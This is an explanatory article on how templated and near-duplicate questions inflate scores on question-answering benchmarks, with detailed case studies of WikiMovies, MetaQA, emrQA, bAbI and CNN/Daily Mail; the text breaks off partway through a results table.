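# How templated and near-duplicate questions inflate scores on question-answering benchmarks

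## What repeated questions are and how they raise a score

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare how well computer systems answer questions. Many benchmarks contain questions that repeat each other in wording or content. A system that has learned from one version can often answer another with little understanding of what it asks, so its score overstates how well it would do on different kinds of questions.

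Most items consist of a question, a source that holds the answer, and the answer itself. The source may be a passage of text, as in *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which pairs 107,785 questions with paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. One paragraph includes the fact that precipitation falls under gravity, and the system must pick out the word "gravity" when asked what causes precipitation to fall. Other benchmarks supply a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. WikiMovies, a film benchmark introduced in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016), supplies both kinds of source. The text source for *Blade Runner* is its Wikipedia article, which gives Ridley Scott as the director, and the graph holds the same fact as the triple (Blade Runner, directed by, Ridley Scott). Some benchmarks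 supply no source, so the system must search for documents or answer from what it learned in training.

Scoring is mostly mechanical. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to a reference answer after a program has removed differences in case, punctuation and articles. "The Indians" therefore matches "Indians", but "director Ridley Scott" does not match "Ridley Scott". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score. For WikiMovies, Miller and colleagues reported hits@1, the percentage of questions for which the system's first answer is correct. When a question has several right answers, such as one asking for Harrison Ford's films, the system only has to put one of them first.

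Designers divide a benchmark's items into a training set, from which the system learns, and a test set, on which they score it. They usually also set aside a smaller development set for choosing settings. The test set is supposed to hold questions the system has not seen, but how well it does so depends on how the designers split the items. SQuAD's designers split by article, so no paragraph appears in both the training and test sets. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021) note in *Memorization vs. Generalization* that it is common to shuffle all the items and split them at random. This can easily put one version of a question in the training set and another in the test set.

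### Templates, near-duplicates and semantic duplicates

Suppose the test set contains the question "Who directed Blade Runner?" A training question can resemble it in several ways.

A repeated question may share a template with another question, meaning a fixed wording with one or more slots. "Who directed Jaws?" and "Who directed Blade Runner?" both fill the template "Who directed [film]?". The way of asking carries over from one question to the other, but remembering one answer doesn't help with the other because the answers differ.

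A repeated question may be a near-duplicate, which differs from the original by a few words and has the same answer, as with "Who directed Blade Runner?" and "Who directed the film Blade Runner?" Such pairs occur without anyone planning them. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) compares test and training questions in datasets gathered from search engines and trivia sites. One test question, "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", also appears in the training set with "does" in place of "plays". Train-test overlap is the share of test questions or answers that also occur, exactly or nearly, in the training set.

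The training item may instead be a semantic duplicate, so close in content to the test item that learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, whatever the wording. "Which director filmed Philip K. Dick's novel about androids and electric sheep in 1982?" shares few words with the *Blade Runner* question, but the same fact answers both. Lewis and colleagues found such a pair about Lindisfarne. The test question describes it as the North Sea island where two saints lived, and the training question describes it as the site of a monastery founded in 653 that shares its name with a folk-rock band.

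The definition comes from Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, who apply it mainly to programming and reasoning problems. In one of their examples, two Python exercises both require a function that flattens a nested list. The solutions use different variable names and methods (one uses a stack, the other recursion), so a search for shared strings would miss the match. A training item also counts as a duplicate if it poses a more general problem than the test item and the same method solves both. They call the presence of semantic duplicates in training data soft contamination. It matters most for current language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text that benchmark designers don't control.

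### Three ways to score without comprehension

The simplest way for a system to answer a repeated question is to recall an old answer. The system compares the test question with every training question, picks the most similar one and returns the answer stored with it. A program that does only this is called a nearest-neighbour baseline. It cannot produce an answer that is missing from the training set, and it never consults a source. Lewis and colleagues built one and ran it on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where it reached 26.7% exact match. BART, a neural language model that they had trained on the same questions, reached 26.5%. BART could in principle compose new answers, but it got only 0.8% right on questions whose answers did not occur in training, so in practice it did much the same thing as the lookup program.

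Recall fails when the test asks about a film that the training questions never mentioned. A second procedure copes with that by recognising the template. Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *SimpleQuestions Nearly Solved*, describe it for SimpleQuestions, a set of 108,442 questions that people wrote, each from a single triple in the knowledge graph Freebase. Given "who wrote gulliver's travels?", their system proceeds as follows:

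1. A tagger marks the words that name something, here "gulliver's travels", and the system finds every entry in the graph with that name.
2. The system replaces the name with a placeholder, which leaves "who wrote e?".
3. A classifier reads this remainder and chooses a relation, such as "author of a written work".
4. The system looks for a triple with that subject and that relation. If several entries fit, it takes the one with the most facts of the chosen kind.

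This got the subject and relation right for 78.1% of test questions. The two researchers put the ceiling at 83.4% because many questions are ambiguous. For example, *Gulliver's Travels* could mean a book, a television series or at least two films. The parts can be simple. In *Strong Baselines for Simple Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, Mohammed, Shi and Lin (2017) included a version with no neural network, which classified relations from weighted counts of words and word pairs. It scored 67.3%, compared with 62.7% for the memory network that came with the dataset in 2015.

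The system answers questions about names it has never seen, and matching "who wrote" to the right relation is part of understanding the question, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. But it is a small part, and a test made of such questions examines nothing else. Asked "Who directed the sequel to Blade Runner?", a system that has learned only the plain template may well match the film's name and the word "directed" and return Ridley Scott, though Denis Villeneuve directed the sequel. Keeping repeated questions out of the test set does not stop a system from relying on templates. WikiMovies allows no question to appear in both its training and test sets, even in different words, but the same templates appear in both.

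The third way is to recognize the type of question and give the most common answer for that type, which requires neither an old answer nor a lookup. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in VQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, "tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that begin "How many". For questions that begin "Do you see a", answering "yes" without looking at the picture scores 87%. This figure is so high because the people who wrote the questions could see the picture, and people rarely ask about a clock tower, for example, unless there is one.

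Balancing the answers across the whole benchmark would not help, because a system can still learn which answers usually go with each question wording, and templates make the wording very easy to learn. A dataset could contain as many "yes" as "no" answers and still have "yes" for nearly every question about clocks and "no" for most questions about whether a man is standing. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much a system can learn in this way from VSI-Bench, a template-based benchmark about objects and distances in videos, where more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". They split the test questions into five parts, trained a text-only language model on four of them, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had scored it on every part. Without seeing any videos, the model averaged 42.7%,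 which was 17.9 points higher than before this training. On MMMU, a benchmark of knowledge questions without templates, the same procedure changed the score by less than a point.

### The score as a weighted average

A single total mixes all these cases together. To take it apart, sort the test items into groups, for instance repeated and new. Let w_k be the share of test items in group k and a_k the system's accuracy on that group. The overall accuracy A is then

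A = Σ w_k · a_k,

where the shares add up to 1.

Suppose 30% of the test questions repeat training questions, and a system answers 90% of the repeats and 30% of the new questions correctly. Its reported accuracy is then A = 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 30 = 27 + 21 = 48%, which is 18 points above its accuracy on new questions. With two groups, this excess is A − a_new = w_rep × (a_rep − a_new), here 0.3 × 60 = 18. It grows with the share of repeats and with the accuracy gap between the groups, and it is zero if there are no repeats or if the system answers both groups equally well.

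Total scores can also rank systems in the wrong order. A second system that gets 50% of the repeated questions and 45% of the new ones right would have a total score of 15 + 31.5 = 46.5%. It would rank below the first system even though it answers 1.5 times as many new questions correctly.

Real scores can also come mostly from repeated questions. About a third of the test questions in Natural Questions repeat training questions, and BART answered 67.6% of those correctly. These account for roughly 22 of the 26.5 points in its overall score.

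The same formula gives the score of a system that always guesses the most common answer for each question type. The groups are then the question types, and a_k is the share of type-k items that have that type's most common answer. With the VQA figures above, such a system would score 0.5 × 39 + 0.5 × 87 = 63% on a test made half of "How many" questions and half of "Do you see a" questions.

This arithmetic may overstate how much repeated questions raise a score, because the new questions may be harder. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, are less likely to fall into the group without overlap, so part of the gap between groups may reflect obscure answers rather than memory. The arithmetic may also understate the effect, because accuracy on the "new" questions may itself be too high. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a language model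 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, its accuracy on the other half sometimes rose too, by up to 22 points, while its scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed the same. They call a gain on unseen items that doesn't carry over to related benchmarks shallow generalization. It could account for some of the 30% in the toy case.

### What "inflated" means

An inflated score is still accurate for the test itself, since a system that answers 48 of 100 questions correctly has scored 48%. The score misleads when a reader takes it as an estimate of something else, usually how the system would do on questions worded differently. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark's items as, in effect, a sample from a much larger set of possible items. If many items in the sample repeat the training data, the score is a poor guide to how the system would do on the rest of that set. Elangovan and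 colleagues similarly say that the test measures memorization but people interpret the result as generalization.

Changing only the split between training and test data can produce a large error in the score. AIMed is a collection of sentences about proteins in which many items come from the same document and are almost identical. With a random split, the language model BioBERT scored 77.9 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. It scored 64.4 when all items from one document had to be in the same set.

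*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) defines inflation as the difference, in percentage points, between a model's score on a public benchmark and its score on a matched version that was not public. Every cause of a raised score contributes to this difference, so repeated questions may explain only part of it.

Whether a score is inflated depends on what it is used for. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that a good memory is not a flaw in a system whose training data are large and varied enough. People repeatedly type the same queries into search engines, so a test with the natural share of repeats may correctly estimate how well a system handles those queries. That score should still not be cited as evidence of reading comprehension.

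### Repeats inside the test set

Questions can repeat within the test set as well as between training and test. When a test question repeats one from training, a_k rises because the system was already trained on the answer or the method. Repeats within the test set change w_k instead, because one topic or skill is counted many times.

SimpleQA, a test of factual recall that OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 questions, and 119 of them ask when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report this in *SimpleQA Verified*, their cleaned-up version of the test. The founding dates differ, so knowing one doesn't help a system answer the others. After limiting each web source to one question, they removed 431 more questions for being too similar to others. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed, from 54.3 to 54.4, even though they preferred to keep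 the questions in each cluster of similar ones that leading models got wrong.

Repeated questions reduce the amount of independent evidence in a benchmark. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), a study in which language models wrote test questions for one another, a human annotator found only 346 distinct tasks among 420 questions, because the models kept producing the same well-known puzzles and trivia. Every model answered every question, so the repeats gave none of them an advantage. But a margin of error calculated as if the 420 questions were independent will tend to be too narrow.

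## Three datasets built from templates: WikiMovies, MetaQA and emrQA

Some designers repeat question wordings on purpose to save money. Instead of paying people to write a hundred thousand questions, they have a program fill a few hundred templates with names from a database, which costs almost nothing. WikiMovies and its extension MetaQA were built this way, as was emrQA, a dataset of questions about patients' medical records. MetaQA and emrQA have so few templates for their size that later researchers could measure how little of the training set a system needs.

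### WikiMovies: human questions with the names swapped

The method goes back to Movie Dialog, a collection of four tasks about films that Dodge, Gane and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Prerequisite Qualities for Learning End-to-End Dialog Systems*, created to test conversational systems. One of the tasks was plain factual questions. They produced these in four steps:

1. They went through SimpleQuestions, the set of single-fact questions written by people, and picked out those about films that their own knowledge graph could answer.
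2. They replaced the name in each question with a slot, so that "What movies did Michael J Fox star in?" became "What movies did [@actor] star in?"
3. They filled the slot with the other actors in the graph, and did the same for every other question they had picked.
4. They divided the result into about 96,000 training questions and 10,000 each for development and testing.

A year later Miller and colleagues used the same method for WikiMovies. They added the opening sections of about 17,000 Wikipedia articles as a second source of answers and raised the number of question classes from 11 to 13. Each class is one relation in the graph, read in one direction, such as actor to film or film to actors. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for WikiMovies* lists 96,185 training and 9,952 test questions and describes them as "templated". "MoviesQA" most likely refers to WikiMovies, since MovieQA is a different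 dataset.

The system that Miller and colleagues tested, a key-value memory network, stores each fact as a pair. For the triple (Blade Runner, directed by, Ridley Scott), the key is "Blade Runner, directed by" and the value is "Ridley Scott". The system turns the question into a vector q and the keys into vectors k_i, and gives each pair a weight p_i that grows with the match between q and k_i. It then adds up the value vectors v_i using these weights:

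o = Σ p_i · v_i

The model adds o to the question vector, can repeat the lookup, and then picks the answer whose vector best matches the updated question vector. When the source is Wikipedia, each key is a seven-word stretch of text around a name, and its value is either that name or the article's title.

This system scored 93.9 hits@1 with the graph, 76.2 with Wikipedia, and 68.3 with a graph that a program had extracted from Wikipedia. To find out what caused the 17.7-point gap between the graph and Wikipedia, Miller and colleagues generated artificial articles from the graph, using 100 templates that produced sentences such as "Blade Runner came out in 1982", so that they could add one difficulty at a time.

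| Source | hits@1 |
|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | 93.9 |
| Artificial articles, one sentence template per relation | 82.9 |
| Artificial articles, all sentence templates | 80.0 |
| One template, film title often replaced by "it" (coreference) | 76.0 |
| One template, facts joined by conjunctions | 74.0 |
| All templates, with conjunctions and coreference | 72.5 |
| Real Wikipedia articles | 76.2 |

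Scores fell 11 points when the facts were put into sentences. Using all the sentence templates lowered them by only 2.9 more, much less than joining facts together or replacing titles with "it" did. The hardest artificial articles were harder than Wikipedia, possibly because they used conjunctions half the time and "it" 80% of the time. Miller and colleagues suspect that real text uses both less often.

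The questions were the same in every row of the table, so the experiment shows a good deal about how the system performs with different sources but almost nothing about its likely performance on other questions.

### A system with no source that got more than half right

One system in the comparison learned a vector for each word and name using only the training questions and their answers, without the graph or Wikipedia. Miller and colleagues included it as a sanity check, and it scored 54.4.

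The third column below shows the scores of the same kind of system on the older Movie Dialog questions, where it reached 50.9 overall. The other two columns show the key-value network's scores on WikiMovies, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

| Question class | Graph (Miller and colleagues) | Wikipedia (Miller and colleagues) | No source (Dodge and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor to film | 93 | 83 | 79.0 |
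| Film to actors | 91 | 64 | 64.5 |
| Writer to film | 97 | 91 | 77.3 |
| Film to writer | 95 | 64 | 61.7 |
| Director to film | 90 | 91 | 61.4 |
| Film to director | 93 | 79 | 52.3 |
| Tag to film | 85 | 49 | 53.4 |
| Film to tags | 94 | 48 | 36.8 |
| Film to genre | 97 | 86 | 46.4 |
| Film to language | 96 | 84 | 45.2 |
| Film to year | 95 | 89 | 3.4 |
| Film to IMDb rating | 94 | 92 | – |
| Film to IMDb votes | 92 | 92 | – |

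When asked who acted in a film, the system with no source did about as well as the one that could read Wikipedia. Guessing a common answer might explain some of the scores on language and genre questions, but not the score on actor questions.

A likely explanation is that the training set contains many of the test facts in reverse. Suppose the test question is "What movies did Harrison Ford star in?" and the training set contains "Who starred in Blade Runner?", with Harrison Ford among the answers. Neither question is a rewording of the other, but the same fact answers both. Neither paper tests this explanation, so it is an inference, though the way the system works makes it plausible. Let e_w be the vector of a word or name w. The system scores a possible answer a by adding up its match with each word of the question:

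score(a) = Σ e_w · e_a

Dodge and colleagues got better results on factual questions when a name had the same vector in questions and in answers. Training on "Who starred in *Blade Runner*?" raises the product of the vectors for *Blade Runner* and Harrison Ford. That product is also part of the score for *Blade Runner* when the question is about Harrison Ford, so the system also learns to answer the reversed question. About 83% of WikiMovies questions are in the training set, so if the split was random, most test questions about people would have a reversed version in it. Two names can also be linked by more than one relation. Stephen Chow directed, wrote and starred in *Shaolin Soccer*, so a training question about one of these roles would help with questions about the others.

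The scores by class fit this explanation. Questions about a film's year have no reverse class, since no template asks which films came out in a given year, and the system got only 3.4% of them right. Questions about language and genre have no reverse class either, but a few common answers are probably correct for many of them. Years may be hard to learn for other reasons, so this is not proof. A direct test would be to remove the reversed questions from the training set and measure how far the score falls.

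Not every system without a source can exploit this. An LSTM, an older neural network that reads text word by word, scored only 6.5 on the same Movie Dialog questions. But in another of the four tasks, where factual questions came up during a short conversation, a memory network ranked a right answer in its top ten for 90.0% of the questions with the graph and 85.0% without it. Dodge and colleagues suggest that these questions covered fewer relations, which made the facts easier to store in the word vectors.

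The IMDb rows look suspicious for a different reason. The dataset turns a film's IMDb vote count into one of five labels, from "unheard of" to "famous", and the key-value network scored 92 on these questions whether it used the graph, Wikipedia or the extracted graph. Wikipedia articles seldom give the vote count, so the network probably learned to give one label that is right for most films.

### What the designers of WikiMovies were trying to do

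Miller and colleagues called WikiMovies an "analysis tool" for measuring how much worse a system does when it has to read documents instead of looking facts up. A large, fixed set of questions helps with that comparison, and it would be unfair to blame the researchers for a use they didn't propose. They also took care to keep near-duplicates of training questions out of the test set, though their rule doesn't cover reversed facts.

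They also checked their main result on WikiQA, an existing dataset with only about 1,000 training questions on varied topics, where the task is to find the sentence that answers the question. The key-value network had a mean average precision of 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an ordinary memory network had 0.52, so the advantage found on WikiMovies held up. Their conclusion about the two designs therefore doesn't depend on templates, but the templates do matter if someone cites a figure such as 93.9 as the share of film questions that a computer can answer.

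### MetaQA: 329,282 training questions from about 500 templates

MetaQA, released in 2017, extends WikiMovies to questions that need more than one fact. Researchers call each step from one entry in a knowledge graph to the next a hop. "Who directed Blade Runner?" takes one hop, while "the movies written by Hilary Brougher were directed by who?" takes two, from the writer to her films and from the films to their directors. The one-hop questions are the WikiMovies questions, and the designers generated the two- and three-hop questions from templates (Linders and Tomczak, 2025, *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering*).

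Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *UniKGQA*, counted the templates:

| Part of MetaQA | Training questions | Templates | Training questions per template |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 96,106 | 161 | 597 |
| Two hops | 118,980 | 210 | 567 |
| Three hops | 114,196 | 150 | 761 |

By then most systems were close to the maximum score. *TransferNet* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2021) had reported 97.5 hits@1 on one-hop questions and 100 on both two-hop and three-hop questions. The system starts at the name in the question and uses the wording to choose which relation to follow at each step. It did just as well with a tenth of the training data.

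Jiang and colleagues went much further and kept only one randomly chosen training question per template. This cut the training set from 329,282 questions to 521, with 161, 210 and 150 in the three parts. They trained their own system, UniKGQA, and two others on these questions.

| System | Training questions | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM | all | 97.1 | 99.9 | 98.9 |
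| NSM | one per template | 94.8 | 97.0 | 91.0 |
| TransferNet | all | 97.5 | 100 | 100 |
| TransferNet | one per template | 96.5 | 97.5 | 90.1 |
| UniKGQA | all | 97.5 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| UniKGQA | one per template | 97.1 | 98.2 | 92.6 |

On one-hop questions, training on the other 95,945 questions raised UniKGQA's score by 0.4 points. The graph supplies the answers, so one example is usually enough to show which relation a wording stands for. The test questions contain thousands of names but hardly any wordings that are missing from those 521 examples, so the test set covers less than its size suggests. The experiment did not test how the systems handle unfamiliar wordings, because it deliberately gave them one example of each wording.

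Madani, Joseph and Srihari (2023), in *Domain Specific Question Answering Over Knowledge Graphs Using Logical Programming*, used only a small general-purpose language model, T5-small. They replaced the name in each question with a placeholder and trained the model to translate the rest into a query in the programming language Prolog. For the question about Hilary Brougher's films, the query would find the films she wrote and then their directors. A separate program put the name back and ran the query on the graph. With 1,000 training examples, the system reached 100% on all three parts of MetaQA in the best of five random samples. The examples included the correct path through the graph, which is more help than an answer alone.

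With only 250 examples, Madani and colleagues' best run scored 98.7 on one-hop questions, 97.8 on two-hop questions and 100 on three-hop questions. They attribute the three-hop result to the small number of ways those questions are worded. UniKGQA, by contrast, scored lowest on three-hop questions when it had one example per template. It had to work out the path from the answers, which gets harder as paths get longer, while T5-small received the path with each example.

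Only about 83 of those 250 examples were three-hop questions, too few to include all 150 three-hop templates. At least 67 of the templates must therefore have been new to the model, yet it made no mistakes. T5-small had already been trained on a lot of English text, which may partly explain this result, but many of the templates are probably also slight variations on each other.

### Why nobody agrees on the number of templates

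This would also explain why the published counts differ so much. Shi and colleagues write that MetaQA has "dozens" of templates, while *CBR-iKB* (Thai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2022) puts the number at 12. Jiang and colleagues mention "a few" in their main text and list 521 in an appendix.

None of these papers explains how it counts templates. Most likely some count kinds of question and others count wordings. WikiMovies has 13 classes of question, which is close to Thai and colleagues' figure, but one class can contain more than one template. For example, "What movies did [actor] star in?" and "[actor] appears in which movies?" are two templates in the same class. A template count means little without a rule for deciding when two wordings are the same.

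The lower figure may be more informative for a system that has learned the classes. Thai and colleagues' system hides the name in a test question, finds the most similar training questions and follows the same relations in the graph that led to their answers. It works much like a nearest-neighbour baseline, except that it copies the route to the answer instead of the answer. It scored 100% on every part of MetaQA, and still did so with half the facts removed from the graph and Wikipedia text available to fill the gaps. Thai and colleagues left questions with unfamiliar patterns of reasoning for future work.

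### How much of the MetaQA score comes from the templates

MetaQA was still hard for some systems despite its small number of templates. The key-value memory network from 2016 scored about 96 on the one-hop questions, but on the three-hop questions it scored only 48.9 according to Jiang and colleagues and 10.1 according to Shi and colleagues. Later systems are a real improvement because they follow chains of relations better.

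The source of the facts affects scores here too, as it did in WikiMovies. Shi and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the graph with sentences from Wikipedia. On two-hop questions, GraftNet's score fell from 94.8 to 36.2, while TransferNet's fell only from 100 to 98.1. The templates made the questions easy to interpret, but systems could still differ widely in how well they found the facts in text.

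High scores on MetaQA don't necessarily carry over to other benchmarks. The best version of UniKGQA scored 99.9 on MetaQA's three-hop questions, but 77.2 on WebQSP, whose questions come from Google's search suggestions, and 51.2 on a harder extension of WebQSP. Templates account for only part of this gap. WebQSP also involves more relations (Shi and colleagues used 572 for it and nine for MetaQA) and has fewer than 3,000 training questions.

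MetaQA also has faults unrelated to the number of templates. Shi and colleagues traced TransferNet's errors on one-hop questions to films that share a title. The graph contains two films called *The Last of the Mohicans*, from 1920 and 1936, and the dataset counts only the cast of the earlier one as correct. Yet Thai and colleagues and Madani and colleagues both report 100% on one-hop questions, and neither group discusses how its system handles these titles.

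Linders and Tomczak found that some three-hop questions need only one hop. One asks for the directors of films by the writer of *Blue Collar*. The intended route goes from the film to its writer, then to the writer's films, then to their directors. But *Blue Collar* is one of those films, and hits@1 requires only one right answer, so naming its director is presumably enough.

In 2025, Linders and Tomczak used MetaQA to test a language model that looks up facts in a knowledge graph and hasn't been trained on the dataset. They chose MetaQA because it sorts questions by the number of hops, marks the name in each question and has a graph small enough for an ordinary computer. Their model, a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, got about 79% of two-hop questions right in the setting they selected. TransferNet had reached 100% four years earlier, but it was trained on 118,948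 two-hop questions, while Mistral was given only a few examples in its instructions. Repeated templates help a system much less when it hasn't trained on them, so MetaQA is still useful for comparing such systems. Linders and Tomczak do list the benchmark's simplicity and flaws among the limitations of their study.

### emrQA: templates for doctors' questions

There were better reasons for using templates in medicine. Privacy rules keep most hospital records out of public datasets, and it takes medical training to write sensible questions about them. Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018), in *emrQA*, got round both problems by reusing clinical notes that experts had already annotated for a series of research competitions called i2b2. They proceeded as follows:

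1. They gathered about 6,700 questions, most of them from medical experts who had worked through 71 patient records, and 976 from a poll of physicians at the US Veterans Administration.
2. A program replaced each illness, test or drug with a slot, and experts corrected the results. This gave 680 templates, such as "What is the dosage of |medication|?"
3. A physician assigned each template a logical form, which is a formal description of the information it asks for. There were only 94 different forms, so on average about seven templates ask for the same thing in different words.
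4. A program filled the slots from the existing annotations. Where an expert had marked "nitroglycerin" and its dose of 40 mg, it could produce a question about the dosage of nitroglycerin, with the whole line from the note as the answer.

This yielded 455,837 question-answer pairs from 2,425 notes. Pampari and colleagues argued that the questions were hard. In a sample of 105, 39% required medical or general knowledge, and 24% required combining several sentences, compared with 14% in SQuAD. DrQA, a reading system, reached an F1 score of 60.6 on emrQA, compared with 78.8 on SQuAD. F1 here gives credit for each word that an answer shares with the reference answer. Pampari and colleagues trained DrQA with only one wording of each question, which removed some of the repetition beforehand.

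In *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020) reached a different conclusion after studying the dataset's two largest parts, Medication and Relation. Medication has questions about drugs, and Relation has questions about how illnesses, tests and treatments are connected.

| | Medication | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 222,957 | 904,592 |
| Templates | 80 | 139 |
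| Clinical notes | 261 | 423 |
| Average length of a note, in words and punctuation marks | 1,063 | 889 |
| Questions per template | 2,787 | 6,508 |
| Questions per note | 854 | 2,139 |

These parts alone have over a million questions, more than twice the total Pampari and colleagues gave for the whole dataset. The two teams evidently counted differently. If Yue and colleagues counted every rewording separately, that would explain why they have about six times as many questions in Relation, but not why they have slightly fewer in Medication.

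Either way, the notes are far too short for so many distinct questions. The Relation subset has more than two questions for every word of text, so many must be reworded versions of a question about the same line of a note, or the same question asked about another drug or illness in that note.

Yue and colleagues therefore tried training on fewer questions. They divided the notes among training, development and test sets, so that no test note appeared in training. They then trained DrQA's reading component on a random share of the questions about each training note. With 20% of the questions in Medication and 5% in Relation, it did about as well as with all of them. Those shares still left more than 100 questions per note in both parts. Because they kept all the notes, their result shows that most of the questions about a given note are redundant, but not that a system could learn as much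 from fewer notes.

Even 5% is a lot compared with MetaQA, where one question per template, or about 0.2% of the training set, was nearly enough. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the source of the answers probably explains much of the difference. MetaQA's graph stores every director in the same form, while doctors describe doses and diagnoses in many ways, so a system that interprets an emrQA question correctly still has to find the right line in the notes.

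The way emrQA was built often made the right line easy to find. The program took a drug's name from a line of the note, put it in the question and used the same line as the answer. In samples of 50 questions from each part, Yue and colleagues found that 96% of the answers in Medication and all of those in Relation contained the key phrase from the question. A system can therefore answer many of the questions by looking for a line that contains the same phrase.

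They also examined 100 questions that the reading system got wrong and found that missing medical knowledge might explain only 2% of the errors. This does not contradict the 39% that Pampari and colleagues reported, which is a share of questions rather than errors. A system can sometimes find the answer by matching a word, even when the question in principle calls for medical knowledge.

The best system had little room to improve. Medical experts wrote their own answers to the sampled questions, which scored 74.7 F1 against the official answers in Medication and 95.4 in Relation. They lost points because many official answers were broken or incomplete sentences. The best system, the older DrQA reader, reached 70.5 and 94.9. It beat three versions of BERT, a newer language model that did much better on other reading tests. Yue and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the unusual vocabulary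 of clinical notes. Another possible reason is that better language understanding helps little when the question and the answer share a keyword.

When experts wrote new questions about notes from a different hospital database, the best model's performance dropped by 40%. Both the questions and the notes were new, so the drop can't be attributed to the templates alone. Isolating their effect requires a template-held-out split, which keeps the same kind of notes and changes only the wordings. Pampari and colleagues had already made such a split for a related task, translating questions into logical forms, and their neural model was about half as accurate on it as on an ordinary split.

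## Early reading datasets and what systems score with part of the input missing

emrQA followed three older datasets in which a system answers questions about a passage. Researchers released bAbI, CNN/Daily Mail and SQuAD within about a year and a half, in 2015 and 2016. A program wrote the questions in bAbI, another program made those in CNN/Daily Mail by deleting names from news summaries, and paid workers wrote those in SQuAD. Systems reached the expected ceiling on all three within about four years. Researchers also found that on some datasets a system could keep much of its score without seeing the question, or without seeing the passage.

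### bAbI: stories from a simulator

Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, designed bAbI as 20 small tasks that each test one skill, such as counting or combining two facts. They compared the tasks to the short tests that programmers write for individual parts of a program. A simulator similar to a text adventure game produced the stories and the answers:

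1. Characters move between places and pick up or drop objects. Rules keep the story coherent, so nobody can drop an object they aren't holding.
2. The simulator records each action as a command, such as "joe get football".
3. A simple grammar turns the commands into sentences. For "get" it chooses among "picked up", "got", "grabbed" and "took".
4. The program asks about the state of the simulated world, for instance where the football is, and looks up the answer in the simulator.

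The vocabulary had about 150 words, and the stories typically involved four people, six places and three objects. In the simplest task, which asks where a person is, the 1,000 training and 1,000 test questions therefore draw on only about four possible questions and six answers. Recalling an answer from training still doesn't help much, because the answer to "Where is Mary?" depends on the story.

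Weston and colleagues counted a task as passed at 95%, a threshold they call arbitrary. An LSTM averaged 49% over the 20 tasks and an ordinary memory network 75%. Their improved memory network averaged 93% and passed 16 tasks, but its training data had labels showing which sentences contained the necessary facts. It scored only 36% on finding a route between two rooms. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) report in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* that other researchers had by then reached near-perfect scores on every task, after analysing the tasks closely and designing their systems accordingly.

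The bAbI paper describes its tasks as prerequisites. A system that fails one will probably fail real tasks that need the same reasoning, but a system that passes them all may still be far from full reasoning. The paper recommends testing the same systems on real text as well. The dataset also comes in a version with scrambled English words that people can't read, since a good learning method should do about as well on it as on the readable version.

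They made one stronger claim, that success or failure on a task would give unequivocal feedback about a system's abilities. That is true only if a system can't pass the task without the ability it is meant to test.

Researchers still use bAbI. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) uses all 20 tasks and warns that the dataset's small vocabulary and cast of characters may limit how far results generalize.

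### CNN/Daily Mail: news summaries with a name missing

In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) made questions from CNN and *Daily Mail* articles to get enough real text to train neural networks. Both websites summarize each article in a few bullet points. A program deleted one name at a time from each bullet point, and the system had to read the article and supply the missing name. A bullet point with three names therefore became three questions that shared most of their words but had different answers. This gave 380,298 training questions from CNN and 879,450 from the *Daily Mail*. The test articles were all from April 2015, later than any training article.

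A system can fill some gaps without reading the article. In a headline about a bra that helps "beat breast X", X is almost certainly cancer. To prevent this, the program replaced each name with a code such as "ent212" and shuffled the codes every time a system loaded an article, so that no code kept its meaning from one article to the next. Hermann and colleagues argued that a system could then find the answer only by reading the article, and that scores would measure reading comprehension.

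On the CNN test set, choosing the name the article mentions most often scored 33.2%. Comparing the words around the gap in the question with the words around each name in the article scored 50.9%, and the best neural network in the same study scored 63.8%. By the end of 2016, the best single model listed in *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016) had reached 76.9%.

Chen and colleagues suspected that the task was easier than it looked. They built a simple classifier with eight kinds of hand-picked clues, such as how often the article mentions a name and whether the words next to it match the words next to the gap. It scored 67.9%, better than all the neural networks that Hermann and colleagues had tried. They also built a neural network that scored 73.6%, and then sorted 100 random CNN questions by hand:

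| What the question requires | Questions | Classifier correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the exact words around the gap | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Recognizing a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Using a partial clue, such as a shared concept | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unanswerable because the program confused who is who | 8 | 4 | 3 |
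| Ambiguous or too hard for people | 17 | 2 | 1 |

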